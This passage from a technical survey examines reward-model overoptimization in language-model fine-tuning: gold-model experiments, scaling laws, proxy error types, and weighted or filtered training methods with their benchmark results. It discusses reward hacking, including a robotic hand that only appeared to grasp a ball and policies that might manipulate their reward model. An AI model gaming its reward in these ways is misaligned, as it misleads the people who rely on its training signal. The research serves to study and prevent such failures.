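The first step deliberately finds whatever the proxy now overrates, and the comparison with a reference policy reveals it. Ordinary preference fitting doesn't determine how to correct the proxy, since it can fix a wrongly ranked pair either by raising the better attempt's score or by lowering the worse one's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two penalties. One discourages corrections to pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. The other discourages changing the preferred attempt's score in a wrongly ranked pair, so the method mostly lowers the worse attempt's score. For A and C, it would lower C's score and leave A's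 unchanged.

These penalties suit a proxy whose mistakes are mostly overestimates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known examples of reward hacking involve such overestimates, and they weaken the penalties over time in case this assumption is wrong. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, their method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed substantially fewer preferences to produce good policies. The preferences came from a simulated judge whose choices followed a standard statistical model. A human judge might miss what is wrong with an attempt that exploits the proxy, and the repair would then leave the error in place.

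## Experiments in which the true reward is known

To find out whether training on a proxy helps or harms, a developer needs true rewards for many answers at every stage of training, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. Researchers instead choose a large reward model, called the *gold reward model*, and treat its score as the true reward. It can score as many answers as the experiment needs, so researchers can see when the proxy reward and the true reward diverge.

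### A reward model in place of people

The design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

1. Choose the gold model. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions.
2. Sample pairs of answers and label the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons and kept a tenth of them for testing.
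3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimise a policy against the proxy alone, and record the proxy score, the gold score and the KL divergence from the starting policy along the way.

They optimised in two ways, with best-of-n and with the policy-gradient algorithm PPO. The KL divergence of best-of-n has a formula, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.)

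### The rise and fall of the gold score

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score went on rising. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for two fitted coefficients, which differ between the methods. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

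The first curve, chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$, still predicted the gold score well when tested on samples up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The second curve can't be right near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Under these formulas, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, so a developer could reach four times the best KL divergence before doing worse than the starting policy. For reinforcement learning the factor is $e^2$, or about 7. Both factors are larger than in the three-answer example, where less than doubling the best KL limit did harm.

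Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, the same $a$ fitted every proxy size, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

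Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because this was true of every answer it was trained on, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, since it would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it.

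The experiments with a KL penalty are directly relevant to exponential weights, because the exponential update exactly solves the penalised problem. Adding the penalty to PPO didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would. For exact exponential updates, raising the temperature is likewise equivalent to training for fewer rounds. Gao and colleagues warn that their PPO result may be sensitive to the training settings.

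They also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, perhaps because each step starts from the last policy and some of the change is unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead. We therefore can't infer a safe KL limit for weighted fine-tuning from one that was safe for PPO.

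Training offline, on a fixed dataset, doesn't prevent the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train directly on preference pairs with a supervised loss and no separate reward model. The policies, with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, were trained to write summaries. As a substitute for the gold score, the study used the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summaries to human-written ones. As the KL budget increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With the loosest budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter model was often at its best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

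Reward-weighted fine-tuning is also offline within each round, but it only partly resembles DPO. DPO's loss depends on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and dispreferred answers, so training can widen that gap while making both answers less likely. The loss doesn't specify which answers should gain the lost probability, whereas the exact reward-weighted update specifies a probability for every answer.

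### Exponential weights and the amount of preference data

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) contains the closest controlled test of reward-weighted fine-tuning itself. It studies how much gold reward a developer can gain from a given number of comparisons, and how far the policy should move to gain it. One of its two optimisation methods is the exact update with exponential weights.

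Their theory starts from a stylised population of answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. An annotator compares $M$ pairs of answers, and a policy then chooses among the relevant ones, staying within a KL divergence $K$ of a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Whatever the method, the average gain over the base policy satisfies

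$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality limits the gain to at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and the best choice of $t$ turns this into $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second term comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant. The expected maximum of $N$ independent normal variables exceeds their mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, and the second term follows from the same reasoning.

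When $K$ and $M$ are large, a policy can come within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound if the annotator compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. This is true even if the labels are noisy.

The formula implies that the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling them adds at most 0.69 nats. A developer who sets the budget below the useful level wastes information from the comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues warn that setting it higher risks overoptimization.

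The theory explains why the gain should level off, but not why it should fall. To show that the bound is attainable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which scores each answer with its expected true reward given the comparisons. For any policy that relies on the same comparisons, the expected proxy reward equals the expected true reward, so optimizing the proxy more strongly can't lower the true reward. The true reward can fall only if the proxy overrates some answers on average, as a trained network may.

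Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any strength of optimisation, then fitted straight lines to these peaks against $\sqrt{\log M}$ and other functions of $M$.

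With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peaks. The table below gives this share ($R^2$) for exponential weighting in four of the settings. In the noisy settings, random noise made the labels disagree with the gold ranking about a third of the time.

| Proxy size | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
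| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The results for best-of-n were almost the same. They are strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, since growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ fits much worse. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm is weaker, because the plain logarithm fits nearly as well and the statistical tests favour the square root of the logarithm consistently only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Each fit has ten data points and two free coefficients.

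The fits also test only half of the formula, the relation between the best gain and $M$. They don't check how the gain depends on $K$ and $M$ together or whether the best budget grows like $\log M$. Aouad and colleagues also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Their smallest dataset covers two prompts and their largest covers 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. It isn't known whether more comparisons on the same prompts would help as much.

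Aouad and colleagues simulated the exponentially weighted policy rather than training a network to learn it. They gave each of the 8,192 sampled answers its new weight and calculated the weighted average of the gold scores. The experiment therefore tests the exact update with a realistic proxy, and it found gains in gold reward. But it doesn't test the effects of having a model fit the update. A trained model would learn from weighted answers to its training prompts and then have to generalise to new prompts, whereas the simulation applies the proxy directly to the answers for each test prompt. Aouad and colleagues list training a policy as future work.

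The reported gains also assume that the developer stops when the gold score peaks. Finding that peak required the gold scores, so a developer with only the proxy wouldn't know where it was.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

How much a proxy gains or loses also depends on where its errors lie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analysed this for exponential weights. They assume that the base policy's true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy rearranges the answers without changing the overall distribution of scores. The KL divergence then depends only on the temperature $\beta$, so different proxies are easy to compare. If $q(u)$ is the true reward of an answer with proxy score $u$, the updated policy earns

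$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

Zhang and colleagues simulated proxies that reverse the order of the best or of the worst answers and leave the rest alone. Evaluating their formula with half of the answers reversed gives these average true rewards, against 0.5 for the base policy:

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Correct proxy | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
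|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The two faulty proxies misrank the same number of pairs. They perform about equally well at first, but as the temperature falls, one approaches the performance of the correct proxy and the other loses most of its gain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that a reward guides training well if it ranks the best answers correctly.

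This conclusion depends on whether "high-reward" refers to the proxy's scores or the true rewards. If a proxy reverses the order of only the best tenth of the answers, the formula gives a true reward of at least 0.9 however low the temperature, because all of those answers are good. The dangerous error is giving a top proxy score to a poor answer, like answer C in the earlier example. Among Zhang and colleagues' simulated proxies, only the one that reverses the whole ranking gives the worst answers the top scores. None of them is accurate except for a few poor answers that it scores highest.

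In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues tested a similar fault on real text. They scored 60,000 summaries from a small language model and reversed the proxy only among the top-scoring ones. They single out best-of-n as particularly vulnerable to such a fault because it selects aggressively.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies. Their rewards were rubrics, lists of yes/no criteria with weights, which GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt and a smaller model applied. They refined the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 two answers to the same prompt and asking it to add criteria that separate them. The answers came either from a good model or from a better one, which they call "great". They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of a stronger model of the same size:

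| Rubric | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weak answers | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

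(The accuracies count ties as errors, so a figure below 50 percent doesn't mean that the rubric did worse than chance.)

The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The great pair made the rubric more accurate on strong answers and slightly less accurate on weak ones, and the trained model did better in both fields. The last two rows fit the theory less well because the rubric with the higher win rates was slightly less accurate on strong answers, but with 1,000 prompts, a difference of 1.3 percentage points could easily be chance. In longer runs, models trained on the least refined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined only late in training.

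The theorem covers the exact exponential update, but GRPO is a policy-gradient method run for a limited number of steps. The training results therefore support the general point about high scores but do not test the formula.

### Errors that slow training down or speed it up

A proxy can also differ from the true reward in ways that help. Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on policy gradient:

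- Harmful errors include high rewards for bad answers, which cause reward hacking, and middling rewards for common bad answers, which delay progress.
- Benign errors include wrong rewards that are still below the policy's average reward, since the answers concerned don't gain probability anyway. Errors on very rare answers also have little effect.
- Beneficial errors include low rewards for mediocre answers that are more common than the best one.

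The last category follows from how policy gradient updates the probabilities of answers. In the simplest version of the model, each answer has its own *logit*, a number that determines its probability, and the logit grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. The logit of a common answer with a small advantage can therefore grow faster than that of a rare answer with a large advantage.

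In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5 percent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50 percent, and three bad answers with rewards of −1 share the remaining 45 percent. The average reward is zero, so the logit of the mediocre answer grows at a rate of 0.4 and that of the best answer at only 0.05. Since probabilities sum to one, the best answer initially becomes less likely. Policy gradient concentrates on the mediocre answer and stalls there, because its gradient vanishes as one answer becomes dominant. Shang and colleagues also prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. Lowering the proxy reward of the mediocre answer to −1 removes the delay.

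The stall doesn't occur with exact reward-weighted updates. Adding 1 to every reward makes the weights 2, 1.8 and 0, and one exact update then gives the best answer a probability of 10 percent and the mediocre one 90 percent. Whenever the best answer has the highest weight, its probability can't fall, because its weight is at least the average. Progress can still be slow, since the odds of the best answer against the mediocre one grow by only 11 percent per round, and the best answer needs 22 rounds to become the more common of the two. But the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the best answer, whereas Shang and colleagues show that policy gradient's delay grows faster than 1/p as the best answer's initial probability p shrinks.

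Because the two methods share their first gradient step, a short run of weighted fine-tuning on this example would also make the best answer less likely. That answer's probability recovers only if training continues towards the exact update.

Giving mediocre answers a low reward helps here too. With weights of 2, 0 and 0, the model gives only the best answer after a single exact update. As in Russo's formula, the gain is larger when the reward distinguishes more sharply between answers. But the developer must have sampled the best answer, because the others have zero weight and there is nothing to train on without it.

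Shang and colleagues tested a practical version of this choice by using GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints in each answer. They either gave half the reward for each constraint or rewarded only answers that satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier, partial rewards could teach the model to satisfy only that one. In that setting, the all-or-nothing reward taught both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because success depended on sampling enough answers that satisfied both.

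In weighted fine-tuning, using partial rewards means weighting each answer by its raw reward, and using the all-or-nothing reward means filtering. Suppose that 3 percent of answers satisfy both constraints, 59 percent satisfy exactly one, and the rest satisfy neither. One exact update with partial rewards raises the share that satisfy both to about 9 percent, while filtering raises it to 100 percent. Partial credit therefore slows the exact update but does not stall it. The all-or-nothing reward has the same weakness here as under GRPO when correct answers are too rare to sample.

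The benign errors are also benign in reward-weighted fine-tuning, within limits. When a filter keeps only answers above a reward cutoff, errors in scoring the rejected answers have no effect unless they caused a good answer to be rejected. An error on a rare answer matters little in one round, but the answer's probability can compound over many rounds. Shang and colleagues' guarantee for rare answers has the same limit, because it covers only answers whose initial probability is below a bound that shrinks exponentially with training time.

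### Predicting the result from the proxy's accuracy

If only some errors matter, a developer might predict the result of training better by ignoring the others. Shang and colleagues propose a *harm-aware accuracy*, which doesn't count a misranking as an error if the worse answer's proxy reward is below the average for the current model's answers to the prompt. To compare it with ordinary ranking accuracy, they trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each against 13 existing reward models. Another reward model supplied the gold scores.

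The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on a standard public benchmark predicted the gains even less well than accuracy on the training prompts. Some individual results illustrate the problem:

| Reward model used as proxy | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy (3B model) | Gold gain, 3B model | Gold gain, 1B model |
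|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.850 | 0.930 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| internlm2-1.8b | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.22 | −1.95 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.778 | 0.878 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest ranking accuracy of the 13 reward models, but it gave the 3-billion-parameter model its second-largest gain. The internlm2 model ranked more pairs correctly, yet it caused one language model to collapse and gave another from the same family a modest gain. No score for the reward model alone could have predicted both outcomes. The covariance identity would lead us to expect this, since the covariance depends on the policy's answers.

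Rafailov and colleagues found a similar gap with DPO, which defines an implicit reward through the ratio of new to old probabilities. The accuracy of this reward on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the trained model's win rate. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. But their proxies all learned from the same gold model's labels, while the 13 reward models came from different developers and had different training data.

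Harm-aware accuracy is a plausible measure for weighted fine-tuning, because the exact update also lowers the probability of answers with below-average weights. But Shang and colleagues tested it only with policy gradient. Like ordinary ranking accuracy, it ignores the size of the reward gaps, so it doesn't replace estimating the covariance when gold or human scores are available.

### Errors that the gold model shares

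A gold reward model is also a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their design, which captures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and human intent. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on those judgements would have scored this behaviour highly.

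Shared errors make the measured gain too optimistic. If $g$ is the gold score and $r^*$ is what the designers want, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_0(w,g)=\mathrm{Cov}_0(w,r^*)+\mathrm{Cov}_0(w,g-r^*)$$

The last term is positive if the proxy tends to give high weights to answers that the gold model overrates. This is likely when the proxy was trained on the gold model's labels. If both favour long answers, training will lengthen the answers and raise both scores, whether or not people find the answers better.

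Researchers often defend the design by pointing out that the gold model is much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which repeats the cycle of labelling and training four times, argues on this basis that a 7-billion-parameter gold model can stand in for human labellers. The difference in size ensures that the proxy will make mistakes that the gold model doesn't, but it doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

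Using one model for several jobs adds a further bias. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found higher gold ratings with larger policies and larger judges, but cautions that the same learned evaluator also selected the checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that differences between models' preferences wouldn't obscure the effect of better rubrics. To check that the gains were real, they also ran medical and financial benchmarks with criteria written by experts. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. Shang and colleagues repeated part of their study with a different gold model and with a GPT judge, and found similar patterns. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on one gold model's quirks, although those without expert-written criteria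 could miss a preference that most language models share.

The policies in these experiments may also be too weak to show the worst failures. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their GPT-3 models to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

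## Language models trained on weighted or filtered outputs

Most of the gold-model experiments used policy gradient, and the one that used exponential weights simulated the update instead of training a network. Other researchers have trained language models by weighted or filtered fine-tuning and then measured something besides the training reward. Their results are better evidence about the true objective when the measurement is independent of the weight.

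### A reward and five metrics from one judge

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on six datasets. ARC, OpenBookQA and SciQA contain science questions, MMLU covers 57 subjects, CoSQL requires writing database queries, and MathDial comes from mathematics tutoring. A simulated user asks the model to solve a problem, encourages it to think further, and then asks for a final answer. In the conversations shown in the paper, the model never asks the user anything, so the experiments test answering over several turns more than asking clarifying questions.

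GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for accuracy, reasoning, comprehensiveness, pedagogical value and confidence calibration, and gave an overall score summarising these five. The training weight was the overall score divided by ten. The basic method, *ReFit*, uses this weight directly, while SWiFt standardises it over three conversations about the same problem. For comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models with STaR-GATE, a filter that keeps only the highest-scoring conversations, and with two versions of DPO.

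They optimised only one reward and report that the other metrics also improved. The gains in the five GPT-4o scores are weak evidence of transfer, because the weight is a sixth score that summarises those five and comes from the same judge. A model that learned to write what GPT-4o scores highly would raise all six scores even if its explanations were no better. In one printed example, about how plant stems carry water, the trained model's last turn discusses only the correct option. GPT-4o gave full marks for comprehensiveness on the grounds that the response addressed all four options, but neither that turn nor the two printed before it discusses option D.

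The most independent measure is accuracy, which the table gives as the percentage of final answers that match the answer key. The model writes its reasoning between special tags in thinking mode and just answers in standard mode.

| Dataset | Base, thinking | Filter | ReFit | SWiFt | Base, standard | Filter | ReFit | SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 37.7 | 69.9 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 56.5 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
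| MMLU | 27.7 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 30.1 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 36.3 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 68.1 | 43.3 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| SciQA | 49.6 | 81.9 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 65.2 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| CoSQL | 20.0 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 12.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| MathDial | 0.0 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 9.7 |

Training on GPT-4o's scores raised accuracy, a measure that GPT-4o didn't produce, on every dataset. ReFit also beat both versions of DPO on every dataset except MathDial. The evidence that weighting beats filtering is mixed. On average, ReFit's accuracy was 6 percentage points higher than the filter's in thinking mode and the same in standard mode. SWiFt's advantage was 9 points in thinking mode and 2 in standard mode.

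### Gains that the weights can't explain

Some of the gains over the base model are too large to come from the weights. Suppose the base policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$ and earns an average weight of $m$, with every weight between 0 and 1. Correct answers hold at most $p/m$ of the total weight, so if $p\le m$, one exact update can raise accuracy by at most

$$\frac{p}{m}-p=\frac{p}{m}(1-m)\le 1-m$$

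If $p>m$, the gain is at most $1-p$, which is even smaller. On ARC in thinking mode, the base model's average weight was 0.647, so the exact update could add at most 35 points, even if GPT-4o's scores separated right from wrong answers as well as possible, but ReFit added 41 points. ReFit's gain exceeds this limit in six of the 12 experiments, assuming the base model scored about as well on the training problems as on the test problems.

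A likely explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model to finish its answers in the requested format. In the plant-stem example, the base model's last turn explains why the other options are wrong but never states its choice. GPT-4o still gave it 8 out of 10 for accuracy, commenting that it was "moving toward the correct answer". Across ARC in thinking mode, GPT-4o's accuracy score rose only from 7.3 to 8.0 under ReFit, while the share of matching answers more than doubled. The share of responses with the requested tags rose from 75 to 98 percent. Training on the same conversations with equal weights would show how much of the gain depends on the reward, but the five baselines don't include that control.

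GPT-4o's overall score, the quantity that the bound covers, didn't always rise. In thinking mode it changed as follows:

| Dataset | Base | Filter | ReFit | SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 6.47 | 6.67 | 7.12 | 7.19 |
| MMLU | 5.87 | 5.34 | 5.59 | 5.59 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.99 | 6.01 | 5.84 | 6.16 |
| SciQA | 7.00 | 7.08 | 7.64 | 7.61 |
| CoSQL | 5.65 | 5.28 | 4.91 | 4.87 |
| MathDial | 2.01 | 2.46 | 2.38 | 1.88 |

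ReFit lowered its own training reward on three of the six datasets. On CoSQL, the reward fell by 0.74 while accuracy rose from 20 to 65 percent. The drops in reward don't contradict the theorem, because the fit to a few hundred sampled problems may not have generalised. There may also be a measurement problem, because the base model's figures look odd. For MathDial, the paper reports a base accuracy of exactly zero with a standard error of about 2 points, but the standard error would be zero if every answer were wrong.

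Comparisons between the trained models avoid this problem, and on MathDial higher proxy scores went with lower accuracy. In standard mode, the three models with the highest overall scores (ReFit, SWiFt and the filter) answered between 6 and 11 percent of the problems correctly, while the other three answered 20 or 21 percent correctly. Perhaps GPT-4o gave high scores to persuasive working on problems where it couldn't easily check the answer. On the easier science datasets, the models that scored higher with GPT-4o were mostly more accurate too, so validating the judge on those datasets would have given a developer little warning about MathDial.

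### What a tighter bound buys

The surrogate becomes loose as the model moves away from the base policy. Qin and Springenberg tighten it with *importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning* (iw-SFT). They introduce a third distribution, $q$, and apply the inequality $u\ge1+\log u$ to $\pi/q$ instead of $\pi/\pi_0$:

$$J_w(\pi)\ge\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{q}{\pi_0}\,w\left(1+\log\frac{\pi}{q}\right)\right]$$

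This bound is tight at $\pi=q$. During training, $q$ follows the model with a delay, so the bound stays closer to the expected reward than the original bound does. However, the ratio $q/\pi_0$ now multiplies each answer's weight. For a long answer, this ratio is a product over many tokens and can become extreme, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth it.

A choice between two levers illustrates the benefit. The left lever pays out half of the time, the right lever always pays out, and the base policy pulls each equally often. Filtered fine-tuning produces a policy that pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average. With $q$ set to the current policy, iw-SFT learns to pull the right lever every time. The gradient of the bound then equals the policy gradient, so training doesn't stop at the exact update as it does with filtered fine-tuning.

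In the earlier example with the robust and brittle programs, unclipped iw-SFT, like policy gradient, would therefore continue until the policy always wrote the brittle program. The tighter bound makes the training loss a better guide to the proxy reward, but $r^*$ doesn't appear in either bound. Qin and Springenberg note the same behaviour in their example, where the policy collapses to a single action, which is the right one there.

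In their language-model experiment, Qin and Springenberg trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces written by another model. The dataset's creators had selected the traces for quality and diversity. Qin and Springenberg then measured the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
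|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning on the same traces | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| iw-SFT | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

The measurement was fairly independent of the weight, which combined the curators' selection with ratios of model probabilities, because the benchmarks compare answers to new questions with an answer key. But the 10-point gain over plain fine-tuning on AIME 2024 amounts to only three more correct answers, 20 instead of 17 out of 30. The gain on MATH-500 is less than half a point.

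The result also provides little evidence about a model learning from its own outputs, since most of the improvement over the starting model came from imitating another model's reasoning. The formula divides by the probability that the other model gave to each trace. Qin and Springenberg couldn't obtain this probability, so they used the starting model's instead, which changes the objective. The loss then corresponds to a lower bound on the average of $w\mu/\pi_0$, where $\mu$ is the other model's probability and $\pi_0$ is the starting model's. This objective favours traces that the other model was much more likely to produce than the starting model was.

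### Using the model's confidence as a weight

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes a simpler reweighting, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the current model gives that token. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* shows that applying this rule to whole answers instead of tokens corresponds to one choice of $q$. It also proves that this choice gives a tighter bound than plain fine-tuning whenever the model gives the training answers unequal probabilities.

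The paper also identifies a feedback loop. Answers that the model already considers likely get more weight and become likelier still, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. The proposed remedy is to add a small KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, which is the "anchor". The experiments trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical examination questions and Qwen2.5-7B on worked mathematics solutions, then measured average accuracy on several benchmarks in each field:

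| Method | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Medicine, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Plain with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Anchored | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

DFT did much better than plain fine-tuning in mathematics, but training on 10,000 medical examples left the model worse than before. Adding the anchor penalty fixed this, although the same penalty didn't help plain fine-tuning. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports that on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1 percent. The paper attributes this to confidence weighting, which reinforces the model's existing predictions and so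 doesn't help when the model lacks the facts.

It isn't clear that the tighter bound causes the gains in mathematics. The tightness theorem concerns weights based on the probability of a whole answer. *On the Generalization of SFT* tested those weights too, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and average accuracy barely changed (15.9 percent before training, 15.8 after). Weighting tokens individually raised it to 31.6 percent. Whole-answer probabilities are so small that weighting the loss by them hardly trains the model, so this isn't a fair test of the bound. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes a normalised way to spread the whole-answer weight over tokens and claims that it is equivalent to the theory. Even so, the comparison suggests that the distribution of weight within an answer, which the theorem doesn't address, matters a great deal.

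### Checking only the final answer

Filtering works well for mathematics problems with known answers, because a program can check each result against the key and a judge's stylistic preferences don't affect the score. STaR, the 2022 filtering method, also uses failed attempts. As Mukherjee and colleagues describe it, the model sees the correct answer, writes new reasoning that leads to it, and trains on that reasoning. A correct final answer is then weaker evidence of sound reasoning, because the model had already seen it. The lower bound for the original prompt also doesn't cover the new reasoning, which comes from a prompt that contains the answer.

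ReST and its successor ReST-EM repeat the cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. Qin and Springenberg interpret these methods as maximising the ordinary surrogate again in each round. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) say that these methods train stably but discard every failed attempt, which is wasteful on hard problems where few attempts pass. Their method trains on correct answers in the usual way and also lowers the probability of wrong ones. The strength of this second update is proportional to the ratio of the wrong answer's new probability to its old one, capped at 1, so it fades as the answer becomes rare. They report higher accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and say that after several rounds, 8-billion-parameter models matched a 70-billion-parameter one.

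*On the Generalization of SFT* includes a direct test of one round of filtering. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, answered 100,000 questions four times each, and a checker kept the correct responses, about 140,000 of the 400,000. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on other benchmarks, with GRPO for comparison:

| Benchmark | Before training | Filtered fine-tuning | DFT on the filtered data | GRPO |
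|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Minerva Math | 8.5 | 14.2 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.9 | 22.3 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 19.4 | 30.8 | 48.4 | 41.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 8.3 |

The filter's gains carried over to new questions, but they were much smaller than the exact update would give on the training questions. The exact update would raise training accuracy, by the checker's standard, from about 35 percent to 100 percent on every question with a nonzero chance of a correct response. The AIME score barely changed, so gains on typical problems need not extend to the hardest ones.

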